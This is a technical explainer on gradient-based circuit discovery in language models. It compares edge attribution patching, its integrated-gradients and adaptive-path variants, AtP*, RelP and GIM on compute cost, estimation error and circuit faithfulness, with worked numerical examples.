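To choose a circuit, a researcher needs to know which edges matter most, but doesn't need the exact effect of each. Suppose three edges have true effects of 2, 1 and 0.01, and the estimates are 5, 1.2 and 0.03. Two of the estimates are more than double the true effects, but the order is right, so the researcher still picks the correct top two. Typically, thousands of edges resemble the third one, and only a very large error would put one of them in the circuit.

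Errors matter more near the cutoff, where effects are similar in size, and when an important edge gets a score close to zero. An important edge can score close to zero when attention is saturated or when positive and negative effects cancel.

In Zhang and Wang's measurements of individual components, attribution patching's average error for the five components with the largest true effects varied from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. Yet it recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2. It missed head 4.11, which ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

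Their measure of agreement between the two rankings, Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Hanna and colleagues caution that for edges this statistic mostly reflects the order of thousands of connections that hardly matter. A single misplaced edge can harm a circuit more. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, which left many of the heads it chose with no route back to the input. Partly for this reason, its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges.

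EAP can outperform ACDC even though it only approximates the effect of patching. Each of ACDC's tests is exact, but the result depends on the metric, the threshold and the order of the tests. EAP scores every edge on the intact model, so its scores don't depend on a threshold or test order, and its approximation errors can do less harm than ACDC's problems. The hand-made circuits used as the standard also contain mistakes, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge.

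The two methods work well together. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues got a better result by running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept than by using EAP alone. Running EAP first also removes most of ACDC's computation. If EAP reduced GPT-3's 128 million edges to 10,000, ACDC would need at most 10,000 tests. It could then remove edges that EAP had scored too highly, but it could not restore any that EAP had cut.

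*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a small number of real patches to correct attribution patching's estimates. In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many of the remaining errors had the same sign. The method therefore patches a small sample of components, takes the median error and shifts all the unmeasured scores by that amount. It uses its other patches on the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Qwen3-32B, this lowered the average error by 14% to 18% compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. It required patching about 1% of the neurons in each layer tested. These scores measure the effects of individual neurons, so making them more accurate doesn't guarantee a more faithful circuit.

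### Four forward passes instead of millions

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, EAP's three passes take as much compute as about 4 forward passes per prompt pair. Patching every edge takes 32,491 forward passes in GPT-2 small and about 128 million in GPT-3, so EAP uses about 8,000 times less compute for the small model and 32 million times less for the large one. Reusing the outputs of the layers before each patch would cut the compute for patching, and therefore both ratios, to about a third.

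Nanda made the same comparison for components. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs about 4, which is about 30,000 times fewer.

EAP needs a constant number of passes, but it also computes one dot product for every edge at every token. Syed and colleagues leave out the dot products when they describe EAP as needing a constant number of passes, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still does so when it gives the required computation as "a small constant number of forward–backward passes".

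### One dot product per edge

Computing the dot products for all 128 million of GPT-3's edges takes about as many operations as 9 forward passes. The model's residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide, so each dot product takes 12,288 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 25,000 operations per token. Over all the edges, that adds up to about 3.1 trillion operations per token, compared with 350 billion for a forward pass.

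The same calculation works for other models. Let *d* be the width of the residual stream, with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer as before. A large model has about 1.5(*LH*)² edges, and each needs 2*d* operations per token, which makes 3*d*(*LH*)² in total. A standard transformer has about 12*Ld*² parameters, so a forward pass takes about 24*Ld*² operations per token. Dividing the first by the second gives

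scoring cost in forward passes = *LH*² / 8*d*

In many large models, each head is 128 numbers wide and the heads' widths add up to the width of the residual stream, so *d* = 128*H*. The formula for scoring compute then simplifies to *LH*/1024. For GPT-3 this is 96 × 96 / 1024 = 9. GPT-2's heads are 64 numbers wide, so scoring takes twice as much compute as the simplified formula gives. The table uses the exact edge counts.

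| Model | Three passes | Scoring the edges | EAP in total | Patching every edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 2.2 million |
| GPT-3 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 128 million |

*All costs are in forward-pass equivalents per prompt pair.*

With attention heads 128 dimensions wide, scoring the connections takes more compute than the forward and backward passes once a model has more than 4,096 heads in total, for example 64 layers of 64 heads. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads. Prompt length doesn't affect the comparison much, because the compute for the passes and for the dot products used in scoring both grows with the number of tokens.

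An appendix to the AtP* paper by Kramár and colleagues supports this arithmetic by listing the multiplications needed for each type of edge between two layers. Edges from heads to the values of later heads take *dH*² per token, and edges to queries and keys take 2*dH*², which makes 3*dH*² per pair of layers. With *L*(*L* − 1)/2 pairs and one addition counted for each multiplication, this comes to 8.9 forward passes for GPT-3. Edges to and from the MLPs account for most of the difference from 9.

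According to the same appendix, the dot products already take more compute than the passes in Pythia-2.8B, a much smaller model. But the appendix uses a simpler formula that counts every pair of nodes in different layers, including pairs that no edge connects, such as two queries. If only the real types of edge are counted, the dot products in Pythia-2.8B take about as much compute as 1.5 forward passes, compared with 4 for the passes.

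The dot products suit graphics processors well because, as Nanda points out, a program can stack the sources' changes in one matrix and the destinations' gradients in another, and multiply the two. Multiplying the full matrices also scores pairs in which the source comes after the destination, which roughly doubles the work, to about 18 forward passes for GPT-3. The program can avoid this extra work by going through the model layer by layer and skipping those pairs.

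Patching every edge of GPT-3 takes about 10 million times as many operations as EAP, even when EAP's scoring is included. For 1,000 prompt pairs of 15 tokens, EAP takes about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 11 minutes, compared with 213 years for patching.

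## What does averaging gradients along a path add, and what does it cost?

EAP takes every gradient at a single point, the clean prompt. An important edge can have a gradient near zero there, in which case EAP ranks it with the thousands of edges that have no effect. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradients over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

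### A curve that is flat at the clean value

Suppose a single number *x* describes what an edge carries, with *x* = 0 on the corrupted prompt and *x* = 1 on the clean one. Let the metric be *f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. Corrupting the edge takes the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The slope of the curve is 6*x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at *x* = 1. EAP multiplies the change in *x*, −1, by this slope, so it gives the edge a score of 0.

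The zero-gradient problem arises where a function is nearly flat, as can happen when a model turns scores into probabilities. Once a probability is close to 1, a small change in the scores hardly moves it, but a large change can still lower it.

If the metric is the KL divergence, EAP gives all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small a score of exactly 0. Let *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ be the probabilities of token *i* before and after a patch. The derivative of the divergence with respect to that token's logit is *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. EAP takes its gradients in the clean run, before any patch, where *q* and *p* are the same, so this derivative is zero for every token. The gradient at every earlier point in the model is a weighted sum of these derivatives, so it is zero too.

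That is a loss, because the KL divergence works for any task and doesn't require the researcher to decide which answers count as right and wrong.

### Five blended inputs

Let *m* now stand for the number of inputs in the average, not for the metric. The EAP-IG score is

score of (*u*, *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σ *g*ᵥ(*k*/*m*), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m*

Here *g*ᵥ(α) is the gradient at *v*'s input when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts, with a share α of the clean one and 1 − α of the corrupted one. The blend is a mixture of token embeddings, since no text lies halfway between "John" and "Sally". With *m* = 5, the procedure for indirect object identification is:

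1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Replace the embedding of the second "John" with 20% "John" and 80% "Sally". Run the model forward and backward, and store the gradient at every node's input.
3. Do the same with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% "John". The last of these is the clean prompt, so its forward pass also supplies the clean outputs.
4. Average the five gradients at each node's input, and take one dot product per edge, as in EAP.

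With *m* = 1, only the clean prompt remains and the method is EAP. On the S-shaped curve, the five inputs give these slopes:

| Share of the clean input | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.96 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0 |

The average is 0.96, so the score is −0.96, close to the true effect of −1. On this curve, *m* steps recover 1 − 1/*m*² of the effect, which is 75% with two steps and 89% with three. A sharper curve needs more steps. If the whole change happened between 0.4 and 0.6, all five slopes would be zero and EAP-IG would miss the edge as well.

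Averaging gradients along the path also makes the KL divergence usable. The model's output generally differs from its clean output on the four blends that still contain some of the corrupted prompt, so the gradients there are no longer zero.

### Sixteen forward passes instead of four

Each blend takes a forward and a backward pass, equivalent to three forward passes, and the corrupted prompt takes one more forward pass. The total is 3*m* + 1 forward-pass equivalents, which is 16 for EAP-IG with *m* = 5 and 4 for EAP. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports times for both methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG took 49.7 seconds and EAP took 12.6, a ratio of 3.9, which is close to the expected ratio of 4.

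The ratio is smaller for very large models, because EAP-IG needs no more dot products than EAP if the program averages the gradients before scoring the edges. For GPT-3, the dot products take about 9 forward-pass equivalents, so the totals are 25 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP. With 1,000 prompt pairs of 15 tokens, that is about 22 minutes instead of 11 at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Scoring all the edges again at every blend would take about 61 forward-pass equivalents, or 53 minutes.

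Hanna and colleagues repeated their experiments on two models with a few billion parameters, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Even at that size, the slowest step was measuring the faithfulness of the finished circuits, not the scoring, so they cut the test to 100 examples per task.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Their main comparison used the six tasks for which they had patched every edge of GPT-2 small, so they could see how good the circuits would be with no approximation error. They hoped to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges, or roughly 325 to 650.

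To build a circuit from the scores, they started from the logits and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. This gives every node a route to the output, but not necessarily one from the input, so they removed nodes with no route from the input before measuring faithfulness.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
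|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6, real patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both pass 0.8, but trail real patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
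| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP stays at 0 until 1,000 edges, EAP-IG does well |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | EAP-IG leads by a wide and growing margin |

On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Leaving out that edge disconnected so many heads that EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits were empty once the disconnected parts were removed. EAP-IG gave the edge a high score and avoided the problem.

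On hypernymy, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit was only about halfway to full faithfulness. EAP-IG's circuit also scored higher than both circuits built from real patching scores. The higher score may not mean a better circuit, since a circuit can score well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, a possibility Hanna and colleagues raise themselves.

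Indirect object identification is the clearest case where averaging gradients doesn't help enough. Real patching beat both gradient methods on this task when it used the logit difference, but not when it used the KL divergence.

### Better at the top of the list

The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate estimates of each patch's effect explain why EAP-IG finds better circuits. The correlation between its scores and the real patching effects was above 0.8 on every task, and always higher than EAP's. But its average error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and any difference between the two methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Over the full list of edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the real one.

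When comparing lists of up to about the 50 most important edges, EAP-IG shared more edges with real patching than EAP did, but it generally had no advantage on longer lists. The better match near the top was enough to make its circuits more faithful, because a few of those edges, such as the one into the first MLP, can determine whether the rest of the circuit works at all.

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect exact estimates. A real patch changes one edge and leaves the others clean, whereas a blended prompt changes all of them together. For example, the outputs of sources A and B from the previous section add up to the totals (3, 2) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the metric is the product of the two totals. Averaged over many small steps between these points, the gradient is (1.5, 1.5).

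| | EAP | EAP-IG, many steps | Real patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from A | −7 | −4.5 | −5 |
| Edge from B | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Sum | −9 | −6 | −7 |

Corrupting both edges at once changes the metric by −6, which is exactly the sum of the EAP-IG scores. EAP-IG divides this joint effect between the edges, and adding more steps would not turn its scores into the effects of patching each edge separately. In this example, its estimate is more accurate than EAP's for A and less accurate for B.

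### Blending each node's output

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch by using a different path. It keeps the prompt clean and blends the value of one node at a time between its corrupted and clean versions. Since nothing else upstream changes, the average gradient along this path, with enough steps, gives exactly the effect of patching that node.

The drawback is that different layers need separate runs, because blending a node in one layer would alter the nodes in later layers. Only nodes that don't feed each other can share a run. The computation therefore grows with the model's depth as well as the number of steps. GPT-2 small has 25 groups of nodes that can share runs, made up of the embeddings, 12 sets of heads and 12 MLPs. At five steps per group, it needs about 375 forward-pass equivalents. GPT-3 has 193 groups and would need about 2,900.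 Reusing the results from the layers before each blended node would roughly halve both figures, but they would still be far above 16 forward-pass equivalents.

This was practical for Marks and colleagues because they worked on Pythia-70M, which has only six layers. Their nodes were mostly learned features, which are directions in the model's activations found by a separately trained network. For these, the plain gradient was accurate in most of the model, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging over ten steps improved those estimates considerably. EAP's most damaging mistake on subject-verb agreement was in the same part of the network.

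Hanna and colleagues tried this path on their six tasks and got circuits about as faithful as those from blended prompts. More accurate estimates of single-node effects did not lead to better circuits. They also tested a shortcut from the AutoCircuit library that blends all the nodes' outputs in the same run. It did worse than blended prompts on every task except indirect object identification.

### Using only the two ends

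The alternative that needs the least compute, suggested by Nanda, averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts and skips the points in between. This takes one forward and one backward pass on each prompt, or 6 forward-pass equivalents. EAP-IG with five steps beat it on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement.

This method would fail completely on the S-shaped curve, because the slope is zero at both ends. Its success suggests that most important edges in GPT-2 small have a usable gradient on at least one of the two prompts. Much of what EAP-IG adds to EAP may therefore come from taking gradients anywhere other than the clean prompt, and only a small part from following the curve between the two prompts.

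### A path that adapts to the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients along the straight line between the prompts wastes steps. For one edge on the indirect object identification task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. They call this saturation and say it makes the scores inaccurate.

Their method, EAP-GP, starts at the clean input and lets the model determine the direction. At each step it measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted prompt. It then moves the input one unit of length in the direction that shrinks this distance fastest:

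γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − *h*ⱼ / ‖*h*ⱼ‖

where γⱼ is the current input and *h*ⱼ is the gradient of the squared distance. The edge scores use the average gradient of the task's loss at the points along this path.

The reasoning behind EAP-GP is open to question. If the metric doesn't change over part of a path, zero is the correct contribution for that part, and flat parts cause errors only when there are too few steps to sample the steep parts. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted input. The case for EAP-GP therefore depends on its results, which are good on the smallest model. The table shows faithfulness for circuits with about 2.5% of the edges.

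| Task | GPT-2 small: EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP | GPT-2 XL: EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Subject-verb | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hypernymy | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Capital and country | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Gender bias | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
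| Greater-Than | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper's headline improvement of 17.7 percentage points was on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 XL, the difference between EAP-GP and EAP-IG on that task ranged from −1.1 to +2.6 points, depending on circuit size. The clearest gain that remained in the larger model was on hypernymy, where EAP-GP led by 14 points with 0.8% of the edges.

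The methods may converge partly because the same percentage of edges makes a much larger circuit in a larger model. In GPT-2 small, 2.5% is about 800 edges, but in GPT-2 XL it is about 54,000. A circuit that large can include most of the important edges even if they are ranked poorly, and nobody could read it as an explanation.

EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on the indirect object identification task, 4.7 times as long as EAP-IG and 18 times as long as EAP. Choosing each new point takes an extra forward and backward pass, but that would only roughly double the time. More steps don't reliably help, and in some cases the circuits became less faithful after the fifth step.

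### How many steps do larger models need?

The usual choice of *m* = 5 steps comes from a test on GPT-2 small, in which Hanna and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits on Greater-Than, but results were similar from three steps upward, and they chose five to leave a margin. In its original use, explaining which parts of an input matter, integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues suggest that circuit work needs fewer because a clean prompt and its corrupted partner are close together, whereas the original method often compares a photograph with a black image.

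Later researchers have mostly chosen a number of steps without testing it again. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* kept five steps for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used ten for Pythia models, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used 30, which takes 91 forward-pass equivalents per prompt pair.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) varied the number of steps on a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They looked for the circuit behind the answer to a single exam question, without averaging over many prompts. Going from 5 steps to 1,000 raised the time per question from 4.3 to 237.5 seconds and did not improve the circuits. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model's total, to do better than edges picked at random.

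They blame noise in the gradients and scores that ignore how edges act in combination, and a finer path can fix neither problem. Using the time to score different wordings of the question worked better. They scored the edges on the question and nine paraphrases, built a circuit from each set of scores and kept the most faithful one. This took 132 seconds, and circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question.

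The Pythia results also suggest that adding steps won't make EAP-IG match real patching. Ten-step EAP-IG was much more consistent than EAP, whose circuits in the larger models often failed to transfer from one set of inputs to another. But when EAP-IG's circuits were the same size as ACDC's, they kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges to match ACDC's accuracy.

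There is no good evidence that larger models need more than five or ten steps, but the evidence is thin because the sweeps cover only models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

### When EAP is enough

EAP is not always good enough for larger models, despite its results on GPT-2 XL. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.25 for EAP and 0.80 for EAP-IG in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a task that requires keeping track of which item belongs with which entity.

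The gap between EAP and EAP-IG narrows when the circuit is large. *CircuitKIT* (2026) kept 70% of the heads and MLPs in Llama-3.2-1B, and EAP scored 0.96 on indirect object identification, against 1.00 for EAP-IG. This test was easy, and when the researchers set the rest of the model to zero instead of giving it corrupted values, the scores dropped to 0.22 for EAP and 0.35 for EAP-IG.

EAP is a reasonable choice for a quick first look at many tasks, or for a behaviour on which it has already given faithful circuits. However, an edge can score near zero either because it is irrelevant or because the gradient happens to be near zero at that point, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the score alone. Adding a backward pass on the corrupted prompt takes only as much compute as 2 forward passes, and an edge whose score jumps when that gradient is included is worth testing with actual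 patching.

EAP can process four prompt pairs in the passes that EAP-IG needs for one, so the same computation could also go into more data. There is a good argument for this when prompts differ a lot. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small and found that an edge's true effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. Using more prompts reduces this noise but doesn't help with an edge whose gradient is flat on every clean prompt. EAP-IG is worth the extra passes for such an edge.

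## How can the important components that gradients miss be found?

Researchers usually use gradient scores to choose which components to actually patch. Patching then shows which components on this shortlist are unimportant, but important components that scored too low are never tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore compared methods mainly by their false negatives, meaning components with a large true effect but a low score.

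### What a miss costs

Their measure is the number of forward passes needed to find the *K* components with the largest true effects and confirm each one with a patch. It includes the passes used to compute the scores, plus one pass for each component patched, in order of score, until all *K* are found. The total would be *K* if the ranking were perfect and took no passes to produce.

Suppose computing the scores takes 4 passes and *K* is 10. If nine of the ten components rank in the top 12 by score and the tenth ranks 5,000th, the search takes 5,004 passes. A few false positives near the top would add only a few passes.

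### Saturated attention

One common cause of false negatives is the softmax, which turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and on the clean prompt Mary's score is 6 higher than John's. The weight on "Mary" is then 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁶), or 0.9975. With the query from the corrupted prompt, Mary's score is 2 lower than John's and the weight is 0.12, so patching the query lowers the weight by 0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at the clean point, with a slope of 0.0025. The gradient estimate multiplies that slope by the change in the score difference, −8, and so predicts a fall of only 0.02, about 45 times too small.

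Kramár and colleagues propose a corrected method, AtP*, which recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, it multiplies the true change in Mary's attention weight, −0.88, by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight.

For queries, this means combining the corrupted queries with the clean keys and running the softmax again. Keys are harder because each one affects the attention of every later token, and recomputing everything separately for each key takes on the order of *T*³ operations for *T* tokens. However, changing one key changes only one score in each softmax, and the other weights keep their proportions. If the old weight is *w* and the score changes by *c*, the new weight is

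*w*′ = σ(log(*w*/(1 − *w*)) + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

This reduces the computation to the order of *T*². The full correction for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

On a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, many of the false negatives in Pythia-12B were queries and keys whose patches sharply changed the attention weights. The softmax fix accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

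### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can push the answer one way directly and the other way through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is −2.0 and its indirect effect is +1.8, so the true total is −0.2. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of its true size.

GradDrop, the other repair in AtP*, blocks the gradient at one layer at a time and recomputes all the scores. Blocking a layer removes every path through it, which disrupts the cancellation. A component's final score is the sum of its absolute scores across these runs, divided by *L* − 1 for a model with *L* layers. The divisor leaves out the run that blocks the component's own layer because that run always gives the component a score of zero.

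In a 24-layer model where the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 22 runs gives 0.02. These add up to 2.44, and dividing by 23 gives a final score of about 0.11, which is half the true effect but five times the plain score.

GradDrop needs *L* extra backward passes for a model with *L* layers, or (*L* + 1)/2 if the program reuses intermediate results. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, Pythia-12B's 36 layers require the equivalent of 72 extra forward passes, or 37 with reuse. GPT-3's 96 layers require 192, or 97 with reuse.

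Kramár and colleagues checked the cancellation explanation on three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had badly underestimated and GradDrop recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect paths.

### When the plain method is enough

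The tests covered Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with single prompt pairs and with sets of 100 or more. Plain attribution patching found the important components with fewer passes than every alternative that used only real patches, including patching components in blocks and then searching the blocks with the largest effects. AtP* did better still and missed only a small minority of the important components. Both methods were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of ordinary text.

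GradDrop doesn't always save computation. On Pythia-12B it uses at least 37 forward-pass equivalents before the first real patch, so it helps only if the plain ranking would have wasted more patches than that. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces GradDrop's benefit. When there are many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and the softmax fix alone for attention components. They recommend the full AtP* for a single pair.

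They also take each neuron's value after its activation function, where the model's response is closer to linear. This loses nothing, since patching the value before or after the function has the same effect. Zhang and Wang later found that attribution patching in Pythia-410M had a median error of 35.2% for values taken before the activation function and 4.3% for values taken after it.

For reasons that remain unexplained, AtP* was notably less accurate on indirect object identification when predicting the effect of patching clean values into the corrupted run, which is the direction some studies use.

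### Bounding the largest remaining miss

With a new behaviour, a researcher doesn't know the true effects and can't tell when the search has found everything. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical test of what is left:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores. Their tests set aside 1,024.
2. Draw a random set from the rest, including each component with a small probability *p*, such as 1% or 3%. Patch the whole set in one forward pass and record the change in the metric.
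3. Repeat this many times. For each component, take the average change for sets that include it and subtract the average for sets that don't.
4. Use a *t*-test to find the smallest effect that the data can rule out, at 99% confidence for example, for every remaining component.

Every pass gives some information about every component. If each pass has a *p* = 3% chance of patching any given component, 1,000 passes patch each component about 30 times, however many components there are.

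The test assumes that patching a set changes the metric by roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. The other members' effects then cancel on average in the subtraction. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by *p* times the sum of its interactions. For example, a component with an effect of 0.1 and interactions totalling −5 would get an estimate of 0.05 when *p* is 1%. Lowering *p* reduces this error, but each component then appears in fewer sets, so the test needs more passes.

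In one trial, AtP* had missed a component with a large effect, and the test found it fairly early. In another, AtP* had missed no such component, and the bound kept tightening with more passes. For many prompt pairs, the test takes far fewer passes than patching all 1,024 top components on every pair.

### Relevance patching

AtP* changes the gradient only at the attention softmax and the blocked layers, while *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) modifies it throughout the model. Its method, relevance patching, still multiplies the difference between a component's corrupted and clean values by a coefficient, but the coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The program computes the coefficient with an ordinary backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants.

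RelP holds fixed the factor by which LayerNorm rescales the residual stream. It also holds part of the activation function fixed. Many models use GELU, which outputs *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An ordinary gradient accounts for changes in both *x* and Φ(*x*), but RelP treats Φ(*x*) as a constant, so the slope it uses is Φ(*x*).

At a clean value of *x* = −0.75, GELU's gradient is about 0.001, while the slope RelP uses is 0.23. If the corrupted value is 2, the output changes by 2.12. The gradient predicts a change of 0.002, and RelP predicts 0.62. RelP's estimate is still too low, but it is high enough that the neuron doesn't rank among those with no effect. RelP uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the clean point, so its estimate would be exact if the corrupted value were zero.

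RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching in eight models, using 100 indirect object identification prompts. The table gives each method's correlation with real patching for four of those models, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
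| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP's gains on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models were very large for a method that needs no extra passes. Results on attention outputs improved much less in most models and got slightly worse in GPT-2 small. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where it improved every correlation but raised none above 0.62. The Qwen2 design alone doesn't explain this, because all three of RelP's correlations were above 0.9 in Qwen2-0.5B. Scale may be the cause, but Qwen2-7B was the only model of its size in the study.

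The RelP experiments used no special rule for attention, so RelP would underestimate the saturated head's query just as an ordinary gradient does. They also applied the LayerNorm and activation rules together, so the gain can't be credited to either one. The LayerNorm rule probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate.

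Corrected scores can also disagree. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran RelP and EAP-IG on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' rankings of heads and MLPs had an average correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a higher index, 0.56. At this scale, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, so it is worth checking the top components with real patches.

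### Positions that back each other up

A component with a working backup has little effect when patched alone, so better estimates of single-patch effects won't reveal it. The random-subset test won't detect it either. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that such backups are common even within a single attention head.

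Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions and copies the values 1, 1 and 0 from them, so its output is 1. Removing either high score moves its weight to the other high-scoring position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

The gradient is close to zero for the same reason. Let *s*ⱼ be the weight on position *j*, and *g*ⱼ the rate at which the metric rises with that weight. The gradient with respect to the position's attention score is

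*s*ⱼ Σ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ), summed over the other positions *k*

If all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences between their *g* values are zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per input depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs EAP with three changes to the backward pass:

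- It divides the attention scores by 2 before computing the softmax gradient, which spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.9% to 6.3%. That position carries different information, so the gradient becomes at least three times as large.
- It treats LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant, as RelP does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose a query is 4*x* and a key is 5*x*, with *x* = 3. Their product is 180, so setting *x* to zero lowers it by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360.

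GIM needs the same passes as EAP, apart from the small amount of work for the extra softmax.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for scoring circuits over a range of sizes. One of its measures, CPR, is higher for circuits that perform the task better, and can exceed 1 if they outperform the full model. The other, CMD, measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's. Across four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, GIM was about as good as EAP-IG. GIM therefore seems better than EAP-IG at separating edges that help performance from edges that hurt it, but no better at finding circuits that match the full model's performance.

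It also did better than real patching on two tasks in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with CPRs of 2.02 and 2.47 against 1.21 and 0.85. In GPT-2 small, real patching did slightly better. As Hanna and colleagues also found, exact single-patch effects don't always give the best-performing circuit.

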